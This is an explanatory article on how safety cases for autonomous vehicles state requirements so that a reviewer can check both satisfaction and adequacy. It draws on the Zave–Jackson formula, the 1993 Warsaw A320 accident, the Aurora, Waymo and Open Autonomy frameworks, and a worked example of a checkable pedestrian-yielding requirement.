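# Safety cases for autonomous systems: stating requirements so that satisfaction and adequacy can be checked

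## Safety cases, requirements and the two questions to ask of them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Developers write safety cases for aircraft, railways, cars, medical devices and military equipment, and in some of these industries the regulator grants a certificate only if the argument convinces it. The alternative is prescriptive certification, in which the developer follows a process set by a standard, on the assumption that the process will produce a safe product. With a safety case, the developer must explain why this particular product is safe enough, in terms that others can dispute.

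A safety case's conclusion holds only for the use and environment that the case describes. A vehicle that is acceptably safe on roads may be unfit for rough ground, so a developer who wants to use it there has to revisit the safety argument.

These arguments are harder to write for autonomous systems such as driverless cars and drones. There may be no human operator to step in when something goes wrong, and components that learn from data often have no precise description of what they must do. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) faced both problems when they wrote a set of reusable safety arguments for such systems at Adelard, a British consultancy, for the UK defence laboratory Dstl. Much of the vocabulary below follows theirs.

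### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is an assertion about a property of the system or one of its parts. Evidence is factual material, such as a test record. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A claim with no justification is an assumption. The top-level claim ("the system is adequately safe") is usually too vague for any test result to support or refute, so the writer breaks it into sub-claims, and breaks those up in turn, until the lowest-level claims can be checked directly against the evidence.

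In an invented example, a university wants to let a small delivery robot use its footpaths. The top claim is that the robot is acceptably safe on those paths, in daylight, at walking pace. One sub-claim is that the robot stops before it touches a person standing in its way. The evidence is two test records, one showing that the robot detected every test dummy from at least 4 metres away, and the other that it never travelled more than 1 metre between detecting a dummy and stopping. The argument is that the robot will stop in time because it needs at most 1 metre and has at least 4.

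That last step depends on more than arithmetic. It also relies on assumptions that the example leaves out, such as that the dummies look enough like people, including people sitting on the ground, and that the testers tried wet leaves. Bloomfield and colleagues call a statement that justifies this kind of step a side claim. They acknowledge that writers often omit side claims for brevity, but say that in a real case someone would have to state and defend them.

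Replacing the robot, the footpaths, the speed and the distances with blanks gives a safety case framework, a reusable argument structure from which a developer can make the case for a particular system. Frameworks vary in how much they leave open. Bloomfield and colleagues compare one extreme to the template for a legal will, where the user only fills in the details, and the other to a word-processor template, which handles the routine parts and leaves the thinking to the user. They see their own as scaffolding, with a lot of thinking still to do. The published frameworks for automated driving also have places to fill in. A reader can learn from a framework what kinds of claim the developer means to make, but needs the completed case to find out whether 4 metres is the right distance or whether the robot achieved it.

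### Hazards, domains, criteria and requirements

A hazard is a potential source of harm. One hazard of the delivery robot is that it keeps moving towards a person it has not detected. A hazardous scenario is a situation in which the system's behaviour could lead to harm, such as a child stepping out from behind a hedge as the robot passes.

The operating domain is the set of conditions the developer designed the system for, which here means the university's footpaths in daylight without ice. In driving, engineers call it the operational design domain (ODD), and it covers roads, weather, speeds and other road users. The domain is important to the argument because a developer can remove a hazardous scenario either by making the system cope with it or by keeping the system away from it.

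An acceptance criterion is the level of risk or performance at which the developer or regulator will accept the system. It may be a number, such as a maximum rate of injuries per million kilometres. In British practice, the criterion is more often that the risk be tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which leaves more to judgement.

A safety requirement states what the system must do or avoid, under specified conditions, for the risk to be acceptable. For example, a requirement might read, "On the university's footpaths in daylight, the robot shall stop at least half a metre short of any person standing in its path." Unlike "the robot shall be safe", this is specific enough for an engineer to build to and for a tester to look for violations.

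### Satisfaction and adequacy

Bloomfield and colleagues bring requirements into a safety case by replacing the claim that a system has some property, such as being acceptably safe, with the claim that it meets a set of requirements. The developer then has to show that the system meets them, and also has to justify a side claim that the requirements capture the property. Justifying the side claim means showing that the requirements are well-defined, complete (they address every applicable safety issue) and valid (they cover the behaviour needed to reduce the risk to an acceptable level).

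Any safety case raises two separate questions. Satisfaction is whether the system meets its stated requirements. Adequacy is whether meeting all of them would make the system acceptably safe in its operating domain.

The robot could easily satisfy its requirements even though they are inadequate. Suppose it always stops half a metre short of anyone standing in its path. It may still run over the foot of somebody who walks up from the side, because no requirement covers that case. Ten thousand more braking tests would not reveal this, because they would only add evidence that the robot meets a requirement it already meets. The opposite failure, in which the requirements are adequate but the robot does not meet them, is more familiar.

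Engineers have long made roughly the same distinction between verification, which checks that a product meets its stated requirements (satisfaction), and validation, which checks that those requirements are the right ones for the purpose (adequacy). The match is imperfect, partly because usage has changed. In machine learning, a "validation set" is data that developers hold back from training to measure a model's performance, which is closer to verification. A developer who reports "extensive validation" could therefore mean either.

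### The formula of Zave and Jackson

Satisfaction has two parts, and the clearest account of them comes from a software engineering paper, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Their account starts by separating the machine, meaning the computer and software to be built, from the environment, meaning the part of the world in which the machine will operate. Requirements are about the environment. For example, a passenger cares where the lift goes, not what state its software is in.

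The relationship they arrived at is short:

W, S ⊢ R

The middle sign, read "entails", means that R follows logically from W and S together. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course page, reproduces the 1997 definitions of the letters.

- R is the requirement, a statement of how people would like the environment to be because of the machine.
- W is the set of domain assumptions, statements of how the environment is without the machine or in spite of it.
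- S is the specification, a statement of what the machine must do, in a form that programmers can implement directly.

Jackson writes E, for environment, where others write W. In *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach the relationship to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

Jackson (1997) gives the example of a lift in *The meaning of requirements*. The requirement, R, is that the car should rise to a floor and stop there. The software has no direct access to the car's position. It shares with the environment only a motor switch, which it controls, and a sensor at each floor, which it can read. W contains the physical facts that connect the switch and sensor to the car's movement. If the motor is on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor. When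 the motor goes off, the car rises another 8 inches and halts. S can then simply require the software to set the motor to "up", switch it on, wait for the sensor, and switch the motor off. Together, W and S imply that the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which satisfies R if that is close enough.

Jackson insists that this is an entailment, meaning that anyone can deduce R from W and S with no further knowledge of the environment. An outsider can therefore test the argument by checking whether the deduction needs a fact missing from W. If it does, the argument is incomplete, even if the fact is true.

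The lift can miss the floor in two ways. The machine may not meet S, for example because a programming error leaves the motor running after the sensor comes on. Or W may be false. If the brake has worn and the car now coasts for 12 inches instead of 8, the software still meets its specification, but the car stops nearly 4 inches too high. Jackson blames some computer-related disasters on straightforward programming errors, and gives the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine as an example. In others, he writes, the hardware may perform correctly and the software may satisfy its specification, but the results are still disastrous.

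Some domain assumptions are much safer than others. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* separates properties that follow from natural laws, which always hold, from hypotheses that only tend to hold ("handbrakes are never used below" some very low temperature) and from expectations about how people will behave, which the machine cannot enforce. Autonomous vehicles depend heavily on such expectations because they mostly have to deal with other road users. Jackson adds that W has to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is in operation, and he singles out traffic patterns and human habits as notoriously hard to predict. A survey of how pedestrians behave around human drivers is therefore weaker support for W than it looks, because pedestrians may behave differently around driverless cars.

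### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

A Lufthansa Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw in heavy rain ran off the end of the runway, hit an embankment and caught fire. One of the six crew and one of the 64 passengers died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes the aircraft as serviceable, and nothing in it suggests that the braking logic did not work as designed.

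The A320 has three ways to slow down on the runway: wheel brakes, thrust reversers on the engines, and spoilers, which are wing panels that reduce lift and so put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Spoilers or reversers that deployed fully in flight could cause a crash, so the software must establish that the aircraft has landed before releasing them. It cannot detect this directly, so it relies on the compression of the shock absorbers in the two main landing gear legs and on how fast the wheels are turning. The conditions, and the delays on the day, were as follows.

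| Device | Condition in the braking logic | Time after the right wheels touched down |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main legs (at least 6,300 kg on each), or wheel speed above 72 knots on both | Fully deployed after 11 seconds |
| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main legs | Began to move after about 12 seconds, full reverse after 14 |
| Wheel brakes | Wheel speed on both main legs above a threshold set by the brake computer | Began to work after about 13 seconds |

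The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change of wind along the approach, and had added 20 knots to their speed. The tailwind was also well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit. The pilot banked to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right wheels touched first, 770 metres past the start of the runway. The wings were still producing so much lift that the left landing gear did not take its share of the weight until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. That left 1,275 metres of the 2,800-metre runway, which had water on it. The aircraft went off the end at 72 knots.

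The facts in the accident report closely fit Zave and Jackson's terms, though the report does not use them. R would be that the spoilers and reversers deploy when the pilot selects them once the aircraft is on the runway, and never deploy in flight. S is the logic in the table. W connects the two by assuming that an aircraft on the runway has both shock absorbers compressed or, for the spoilers, both sets of main wheels turning fast. For nine seconds W was false. The right wheels were down, the nose wheel touched down three seconds after them, and the crew believed that they had landed. R failed even though the machine met S throughout, so testing the software against S would have found nothing wrong.

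One could quibble that an aircraft with one main leg unloaded has not really landed. In that case W was true, and R was inadequate because it made no provision for half-landed aircraft. Whether the same nine seconds count as a false assumption or an inadequate requirement depends on what "on the runway" means. A safety case has to define such terms before anyone can say which of its parts has failed.

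The investigators considered the crew's decisions, not the braking logic, the main cause, because the crew could still have abandoned the landing. They listed the design as something that also affected the crew's actions. The distances suggest that the delay in braking mattered. The aircraft covered 755 metres between the first touchdown and the second, and at its average rate of deceleration it would have needed about 310 metres more runway to stop. But the investigators did not claim that earlier braking would have saved it, and wheel brakes do little on a wet runway while the wings still carry much of the weight.

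Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw also found that the crew could not override the lock-out, and recommended that the manufacturer look into a way to use spoilers and reversers in an emergency even when the logic's criteria were not met. In the formula, this would change S so that R no longer depended entirely on what the sensors implied about the landing.

### Whether R is enough

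Even if W is true, the machine meets S, and R follows, the formula does not settle a third question, which is whether R is enough for the system to be acceptably safe.

Van Lamsweerde's running example, a car handbrake, shows how R can go wrong. The requirement is that an automatic handbrake shall release when the engine speed rises, since a driver who wants to set off presses the accelerator. But van Lamsweerde also lists, among the facts about the car, that the engine speed rises when the air conditioner starts. A handbrake that meets the requirement will therefore release on a car parked on a hill when someone turns on the air conditioner.

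One response is to state the requirement at a higher level. If R becomes "the handbrake releases only when the driver wants to set off", then "a rise in engine speed means that the driver wants to set off" becomes a domain assumption, and a false one, so the formula catches the error after all. This is worth doing, and it means that a reviewer should always ask at what level a developer has stated the requirements. But the new R raises the same question as the old one, because the driver may want to set off while a child is standing in front of the car. Restating R at ever higher levels eventually leads to "acceptably safe", which is a judgement about how much risk people should have to bear. That judgement has to come from the acceptance criterion, because logic cannot supply it.

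The 1997 definitions are of limited help here because they describe a requirement as an expression of the customer's desires, and most of the people a driverless car might hit are not its customers. An argument for adequacy has to cover them too, by showing that the requirements deal with the hazardous scenarios in the operating domain and that the remaining risk meets the criterion.

The criterion matters even earlier for components that learn from data. Entailment applies to statements that are true or false, whereas a learned pedestrian detector will miss some fraction of pedestrians. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to show with certainty that such a system meets its requirements, however well they are written, and recommend that developers define a threshold of acceptable performance as clearly as they can. Testers can check satisfaction by measuring whether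 the detector reaches the threshold, but more test results of the same kind will not settle adequacy, which depends on whether the threshold is high enough.

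## What can be checked when the requirements are not stated

Testers can check whether a system satisfies a requirement only if the requirement is written down. For example, they cannot tell whether a pedestrian detector reaches its threshold if nobody has stated the threshold. Without stated requirements, a reviewer can still check whether the argument is coherent, whether the developer followed a sensible process and whether the evidence exists. These checks are useful, but passing them does not show that the system meets its requirements.

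Suppose the university receives a safety case for its delivery robot that claims "the robot meets its stopping requirement" and cites a test record as evidence. According to the record, the robot stopped 30 centimetres short of the dummy every time. It failed every test if the requirement is to stop at least half a metre short, but passed them all if the requirement is only to avoid contact. Without the requirement, a reviewer can confirm that the record is genuine and that competent people ran the tests, but can't tell whether the robot passed.

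In Bloomfield and colleagues' template for evidence, a report supports a claim X only if it purports to demonstrate X and is trustworthy. They suggest arguing for trustworthiness from good process, competent people, configuration management and adequate security. A reviewer can examine all of these without knowing what X is, but needs to know X to judge whether the report is relevant to it.

A reviewer learns more when a safety case fails such a check than when it passes. If the developer never did a hazard analysis, or supports a claim only with a plan to collect evidence later, the safety case has a fault whatever the requirements turn out to be.

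### Swapping a property for a blank

The substitution step in the templates of Bloomfield and colleagues shows more exactly what is missing when the requirements are not stated. The original claim, C1, is here that the system is acceptably safe. The claim that replaces it, C2, is that the system meets a set of requirements, R. A side claim, SC1, justifies the substitution.

If a safety case does not state R, C2 becomes "the system meets its requirements". If this means only that the system meets some set of requirements, it is true of every system, including a robot that runs people over but meets a requirement to weigh less than a tonne.

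SC1 is supposed to rule out such cases, so the two claims should be read together. Combined, they mean that the system meets some set of requirements and that meeting that set is enough to make it acceptably safe. This is equivalent to C1. If such a set exists, the system is acceptably safe. Conversely, if the system is acceptably safe, such a set exists, because it could contain just the requirement "be acceptably safe". The reviewer therefore still has a claim that is too vague to test.

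The evidence for the side claim is also weaker when the requirements are not stated. To show that requirements are well-defined, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest the minutes of a review by qualified people. Without the requirements, a reader can confirm only that the review took place. For completeness, they suggest a matrix that maps the requirements to each known hazard. If the requirements are blanked out, the reader can still usefully see which hazards the developer identified, but not whether anything addresses them. To check validity, the reader needs a specified level of acceptable risk to compare the remaining risk with, and perhaps more than one level, since people who maintain a robot face different risks from people who walk past it.

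Updates make the problem worse. Bloomfield and colleagues divide the claim that a system meets its requirements into two claims, one about the day of deployment and one about the future, and they expect autonomous systems to change faster than most. A reviewer can check whether this month's software still meets the requirements only if the requirements have been stated.

In practice, R is usually at least partly stated. An example of a high-level requirement in the report by Bloomfield and colleagues is "The system shall limit the risk of injury or death for non-involved persons". This identifies the harm and the people to protect, but not how much risk is too much. Bloomfield and colleagues expect more detailed requirements to set that limit. Most of the requirements that developers of automated driving have published are also partly stated, so it is useful to ask which parts are missing.

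### What the published frameworks contain

Uber's self-driving unit, Uber ATG, published a safety case framework under a Creative Commons licence in July 2019, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, bought the unit in 2021, adopted the framework, and has since published its own version. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, explained its general approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) and its criteria for approving a new release in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). The other framework considered here, *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024), is for any developer to adapt. Wagner and Carlan wrote it at Edge Case Research, which advises on and assesses the safety of autonomous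 vehicles.

| Framework | Public | Named, but not given | What an outsider can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber ATG and Aurora | The top four levels of claims; the broad operating domain; a few driving rules | Safety indicators and their thresholds; the tests for closing each claim; most of the evidence | Which subjects Aurora argues about and how it closes a claim |
| Waymo | Twelve criteria, most of the quantities behind them, and who approves a release | Targets, passing scores and the results for a given release | What Waymo weighs before a release, but not whether a release passed |
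| Open Autonomy | Nine levels of claims | Risk criteria, which each adopter supplies; templates for the evidence; the catalogue of indicators | Whether the argument has gaps, but nothing about any vehicle |

### Claims without thresholds

Aurora's top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Aurora divides it into five.

- Proficient: the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
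- Fail-safe: it is acceptably safe when something on it breaks.
- Continuously improving: the company evaluates and resolves every potential safety issue it has identified that poses an unreasonable risk.
- Resilient: the vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- Trustworthy: the enterprise itself deserves trust.

Three of Aurora's five claims use the phrase "acceptably safe", and a fourth depends on "unreasonable risk", which is the same idea stated negatively. Readers can see from the five claims where Aurora looks for danger, and can object if they think it has missed a whole category. But the claims at this level don't define how safe is safe enough.

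The lower claims are more specific, but they often describe activities. One of them, G3.1, reads in full: "Safety performance indicators are measured, analyzed, and used to monitor safety." Aurora gives it as an example of a claim, and lists test results, peer reviews, audits and assessments as kinds of evidence that might support a claim. A company would satisfy the wording of G3.1 if it measured a single indicator, got a very poor result and discussed it every month.

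Another claim is that Aurora reviews prevailing industry standards and documents how it adheres to them. Beuse and Lieu (2023) explain in *Assurance Through Safety Cases* that Aurora deliberately did not name the standards, so that it could drop an outdated one without rewriting the argument. They say the framework sets out what the finished argument must achieve and lets engineering teams decide how to achieve it.

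They also describe the framework as a superset, from which Aurora tailors a separate case for each use. The case for trucks with a human operator on board includes claims about hiring and training operators. The case for driverless trucks omits those claims and adds others, such as the claim that the truck can bring itself to a safe state when it detects a fault. So even a reader who had all the claims in the framework would need to know which ones apply to a particular truck.

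Aurora discloses more about where the trucks will drive. Its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists public roads in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, speed limits from 25 to 75 mph, dense traffic, and both day and night. The report also contains at least one plain requirement, that the truck must stop at red lights. Aurora's engineers build this in as a fixed rule and let the system learn how to drive well within such rules. Someone without access to Aurora's files could show a violation by filming a truck running a red light.

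The safety report's list of driving conditions does not separate those planned for the launch from those planned for the rest of 2025. In its *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025), Aurora planned to launch in April and add "validated night driving and rainy conditions" in the second half of the year. Someone who read only the safety report could easily think that the safety case for the launch covered night driving.

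An outsider can also compare a framework with a standard. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a safety standard for autonomous products that relies heavily on safety cases. Researchers have assessed how far Uber's framework conforms to it, although Uber had not claimed that it did. Because this compares only the two texts, a good match would mean that the framework has a place for most of what the standard requires, but would not show whether the vehicle drives well.

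### Ninety-nine per cent complete

Aurora decided not to run driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston until it had closed the safety case for that route. It tracked progress with an "Autonomy Readiness Measure", which the shareholder letter defines as "a weighted measure of completeness across all claims". The measure was 97% at the end of October 2024 and 99% at the end of January 2025. Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* reported that the safety case was "99% complete".

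Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* explains how a claim is closed. A team first writes a "definition of done", which states what satisfying the claim means and what evidence it requires. Teams from across the company collect the evidence, and Aurora's own Safety Case Leads evaluate it, asking for more if they are not convinced. The claim is closed once the evidence meets expectations. Any threshold for a claim like G3.1 is probably in its definition of done, but Aurora has published the procedure and not the definitions.

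The 99% is the weighted share of the work for which Aurora's assessors had accepted the company's evidence under the company's own definitions. It is a reasonable figure to give shareholders who want to know whether a launch planned for April is on schedule, but it does not measure the probability that the truck is safe or the share of hazards that Aurora had under control.

Readers cannot tell from the 99% figure how serious the remaining work was, because the letter gives neither the weights nor the open claims. If there were 400 equally weighted claims, four would still be open at 99%. All four might concern paperwork, or one might be the claim that the truck can pull over safely after its main computer fails. A safety case depends on all its necessary claims, so a single one left open can undermine the conclusion. Aurora evidently agreed, since it did not treat 99% as enough to launch.

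The percentage would also rise if somebody made the definitions of done easier to meet. There is no sign that anyone at Aurora did so, but nobody could tell from the percentage alone, even if it were 100%.

The same letter contains another percentage, which is more useful to readers because they can compare it with an expected value. Aurora expected about 90% of its loads to need no on-site support by the time of the launch. A footnote defines which miles count, including miles on which a truck received help that Aurora's analysts later judged unnecessary. The figure for the last quarter of 2024 was 79%. Aurora blamed a software fault in the first two weeks and gave 88% for the rest of the quarter, so the quarter fell short with or without those weeks. The measure is mainly about cost, because on-site support is the most expensive kind. Aurora gave its shareholders no expected value for any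 safety indicator in the safety case.

### Criteria without targets

Waymo has published more of what would go into R. In the 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues take "absence of unreasonable risk" as the top-level goal. They follow ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that can arise even when nothing is broken, in pairing acceptance criteria with validation targets, which are values a developer uses to argue that the criteria are met. These are the right things to specify, but they chose to explain their method rather than set out the claims, and they call the result "a methods paper, not a results paper".

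The 2025 paper contains twelve acceptance criteria. Some concern how the vehicle drives, including how often it would crash, how it behaves around pedestrians and cyclists, whether it obeys traffic rules and whether it gets stuck in people's way. Others concern whether Waymo has finished a process, such as its safety analyses or its work on known bugs.

The criterion for collision avoidance shows how detailed Waymo's criteria are. Waymo's engineers test the system in conflicts that other road users start, and compare it with an internal reference model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. In each scenario, they rate the system as better than, worse than or about the same as the model, both on whether a collision happens and on how badly it would hurt someone. Each group of scenarios has a minimum passing score.

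Favarò and colleagues do not give the scores. For predicted crashes, they describe a rate per million miles, broken down by severity and compared with an adjusted human benchmark, but they do not give the margin that Waymo requires. In the criterion for high-severity risks, they print ">X%" in place of a number. They state that the paper leaves out targets and quantitative benchmarks, and they refer readers to other publications for how Waymo sets some of them. They also argue that industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to use and then on minimum benchmarks.

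An outsider can argue about adequacy before seeing any targets, for example by claiming that an attentive driver is a better benchmark than an average one, or that the twelve criteria overlook some kind of harm. But without the targets, the outsider cannot tell whether a particular release passed.

Publishing all the targets would not let outsiders fully check a release decision, because Waymo does not simply require a pass on each of the twelve criteria. No criterion formally outranks the others, and Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom determines the decision, although single events have blocked whole deployments. A requirement that has not passed verification does not automatically stop a release. Waymo's staff assess the risk it poses and track it if the risk is above "very low". Waymo makes the final decision by an overall qualitative judgement, because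 Favarò and colleagues do not think anyone can yet combine so many different kinds of risk into one number. They may well be right, but an outsider would then need Waymo's reasons for the decision as well as the figures.

The paper is clearest about who sets the targets. Each method's owner recommends a target, a committee of senior leaders reviews it, and a Safety Board approves it, all before the evaluation begins. Setting the target first is good practice because it stops people from picking one that the release has already met. The team that writes the safety case is separate from the people who run the methods, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. However, outsiders can rely only on Waymo's description of this process.

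In *Safe to Deploy*, Waymo's blog post about the paper, chief safety officer Mauricio Peña says the company wants to help officials and the public understand "what 'safe enough' truly looks like". The twelve criteria explain much of what Waymo means by "safe", but without the targets they don't show what level of safety Waymo considers enough.

### Criteria left to the adopter

The Open Autonomy framework deliberately leaves each adopter to set its own risk acceptance criteria. Wagner and Carlan divide the claim that the autonomous driver is safe enough for its operating domain into three: the organisation is safe ("Live It Right"), the system is safe by design ("Engineer It Right") and its operation is safe ("Operate It Right"). They write in the main text that the adopter's criteria must fit best practice, regulation and the expectations of society, but in a footnote that what counts as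 unreasonable depends on the organisation's "risk appetite". A company with a large risk appetite could therefore set criteria that are consistent with the footnote but don't meet the requirements in the main text, and an outsider would need to see the criteria to notice.

The framework does have a place for the numbers. For each hazard, the developer draws a fault tree, a model of how separate causes combine to produce the hazard. The developer can divide a total risk budget among the causes by setting a risk target at each point in the tree. The developer also attaches indicators to the claims and monitors them on the road. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim may be false. For example, if the tree assumes that the perception system loses track of a pedestrian once in a million encounters, but the fleet's records show once in ten thousand, reviewers can see which assumption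 is wrong. A case with these numbers filled in would be much easier to check than one made of claims like G3.1.

Wagner and Carlan published the first nine levels of claims but withheld the templates for the supporting evidence. This is a little inconsistent with their statement that safety should be a condition of deployment and "not a competitive advantage". They also invite readers to submit defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or the step that supports it. Readers can find some defeaters from the structure alone. For example, it has no cybersecurity argument yet, as Wagner and Carlan acknowledge, so a developer using the current framework would have to add one.

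### Why not leave the requirements out?

A developer could fairly reply that a framework should be general. If Aurora had written a stopping distance into its framework, it would have needed a different framework for every truck, road and speed. Beuse and Lieu add that prescriptive wording could make the argument rigid, and even invalid when circumstances change.

This is a good reason to leave the details out of a framework, but not out of the finished case, where somebody has to supply them for a particular truck on a particular road. The risk of becoming invalid is also not always a drawback. If Aurora's case stated which edition of a standard it followed and that edition turned out to be flawed, the case ought to become invalid, because that is how a reviewer would learn that something needed attention. A developer can keep the framework general and still make each case specific by attaching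 a dated list of standards to it. Beuse and Lieu suggest much the same when they give a library of identified standards as possible evidence for the general claim. Leaving the details out of the framework becomes a problem only when someone offers the framework itself as evidence that a vehicle is safe.

Another reply is that the requirements exist but are private, which is quite likely true. In the 2025 paper, Favarò and colleagues describe requirements that each have "measurable and explicit verification items", which suggests that Waymo's engineers have written down a great deal that the public has not seen. A reviewer needs the stated requirements to check them, but they do not have to be published, since a reviewer may have access under a confidentiality agreement.

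What outsiders can conclude from an independent review depends on what the reviewer saw. Axios reports that Gatik, which runs autonomous vehicles between warehouses and similar sites, hired an outside auditor to validate its safety case. The audit is evidence about Gatik's vehicles if the auditor had the thresholds and the results, but only about the structure of the argument if the auditor saw nothing else. A team from Edge Case Research reviewed Uber's framework before Uber published it, but even a careful review could not have established that any car met its requirements, because a framework does not contain the results for any car. A company that announces an independent review should therefore say who the reviewer was and whether the reviewer examined the requirements themselves.

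The strongest objection is that stating requirements does not matter if the vehicles do not crash. People license human drivers without a specification of how they perceive pedestrians. If a fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do, it may seem pedantic to ask what its stopping requirement was. Outcomes also have a major advantage over internal documents because outsiders can sometimes count them.

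Someone still has to decide which outcomes count. Suppose that over 100 million miles a driverless fleet has 200 crashes, 30 of which injure a pedestrian, while human drivers covering the same miles on the same roads have 400 crashes, 20 of which injure a pedestrian. The fleet passes if the criterion is fewer crashes than human drivers, but fails if it is no more crashes that injure pedestrians. A usable criterion has to specify which harms count, how to weigh them, which human drivers to compare with (all of them, or only sober and attentive ones), on which roads, and by what margin the fleet must do better. "Fewer crashes than people" is a poorly stated requirement because it leaves most of this unspecified. A reviewer who accepts outcomes in place of many detailed requirements is still relying on one requirement, and needs it in writing.

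Favarò and colleagues at Waymo do not think that aggregate rates are enough, even though Waymo has more crash data than its competitors and would clearly benefit from relying on it. They also want evidence about behaviour in single events, and call the choice between the two a false one. A car that ran red lights only on empty streets could do so for years without affecting its crash rate.

Crash rates also come too late to inform the decision to launch. Aurora began driverless operations in 2025 and passed 250,000 driverless miles in January 2026, according to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), which is still far too few to show much about deaths. Before the launch, the closest substitute for outcome data was a simulation. Aurora reconstructed fatal collisions on Interstate 45 in Texas, replaced the vehicle that had started each one with its own system, and found that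 none of them would have happened. This is encouraging because it suggests that the system would not have repeated those particular human mistakes, but collisions caused by human drivers reveal little about mistakes that only a computer would make.

A crash record, even a long and excellent one, describes only the software that was running at the time. When the developer installs a new release, the old crash rate still applies only if the new software behaves at least as well in the respects that kept people safe before. A reviewer can't check this unless those respects are stated.

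## How to write a safety requirement that can be checked

Testers would struggle to check the requirement "the vehicle shall yield to pedestrians", though few people would object to it. If a car brakes hard and stops 20 centimetres from a woman who has just stepped off the kerb, testers might disagree about whether it yielded. They might also disagree about whether the requirement applies when someone steps out from behind a van 5 metres ahead, too close for a car travelling at normal speed to stop in time.

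### Rewriting "yield to pedestrians"

The rewritten requirement below is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from any developer or regulator.

"Yield" has to give way to something a tester can observe, such as contact between the vehicle and the pedestrian. But no vehicle could avoid contact in every case, because a pedestrian can always step out at the last moment. The requirement therefore needs a triggering condition. Here, it applies when a pedestrian enters the road at least 2.5 seconds ahead, meaning that the vehicle would take at least 2.5 seconds to reach that point at its current speed. It also needs a top speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car at 100 km/h covers about 69 metres in 2.5 seconds, but needs about 78 metres to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². Finally, a learned detector will sometimes miss a pedestrian, so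 "never" has to become a rate. The result is:

*At up to 40 km/h, when a pedestrian enters the road at least 2.5 seconds ahead, contact occurs in at most 1 in 10,000 such encounters, shown at 95% confidence.*

| Part | In the example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Town streets without ice, at up to 40 km/h | The developer tests only on easy roads |
| Triggering condition | A pedestrian enters the road at least 2.5 seconds ahead | The requirement demands the impossible |
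| Required behaviour | The vehicle avoids contact | Testers disagree about what counts as yielding |
| Measured quantity | The share of encounters that end in contact | Testers count different things, such as contacts per kilometre |
| Threshold | 1 in 10,000 | Any result could pass |
| Confidence level | 95% | Three lucky runs could pass |
| Domain assumptions | The road has enough grip for the vehicle to stop in time; pedestrians do not run towards it | The vehicle passes on the test track and fails on the street |

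The sentence leaves out the domain assumptions and most of the operating domain. They can go in another document, as long as a reviewer can find them.

The confidence level describes the evidence, not the vehicle. At 95% confidence, a vehicle that is worse than the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. To demonstrate such a small rate at that confidence level, the developer needs far more than 10,000 encounters.

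A car could satisfy the new version without yielding in any ordinary sense, by always stopping 20 centimetres short of people or by making them jump out of its way, so the developer needs another requirement on how much room to leave. The new version also applies only up to a top speed, so a car doing 41 km/h cannot violate it even if it hits someone. The safety case must therefore separately limit how fast the car drives where people may step out.

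### Checking that a vehicle could meet it

At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, a vehicle covers about 28 metres in 2.5 seconds. If it takes half a second to start braking, it travels 5.6 metres first. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes another 10.3 metres (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). The vehicle stops in about 16 metres, with 12 metres to spare.

The developer can use the spare distance to allow for a slower reaction or a slippery road. The vehicle could take up to about 1.6 seconds to start braking and still stop in time. If it reacts in half a second, it could stop in time on any road where it can brake at 2.8 m/s² or more. Many wet roads allow braking this hard, but ice does not, so the operating domain excludes ice.

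By the same arithmetic, a vehicle that needs 16 metres to stop can avoid a pedestrian who enters the road as little as 1.4 seconds ahead. The requirement does not cover pedestrians who enter between 1.4 and 2.5 seconds ahead, even though the vehicle could stop for them. A developer may have good reasons for leaving them out, but has to give those reasons when arguing that the whole set of requirements is adequate.

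Physics therefore permits a vehicle to meet the requirement. Whether a learned detector will notice enough pedestrians in time is much harder to predict.

### Why machine learning makes requirements harder to write

Bloomfield and colleagues list a dozen qualities of a good requirement. Machine learning puts particular strain on five of them.

A requirement should be unambiguous. Engineers can define "pedestrian" in a document, but a learned detector gets its definition from the people who labelled its training images. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. Pedestrians are probably easier to label than web pages, but a labeller still has to decide whether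 a child on a scooter counts as one.

Requirements should also be consistent, which normally means that they do not contradict each other. Bloomfield and colleagues extend this to training data, where similar objects should be labelled similarly, for example with equally tight bounding boxes. A reviewer is much less likely to notice two contradictory labels among a million images than two contradictory sentences in a specification.

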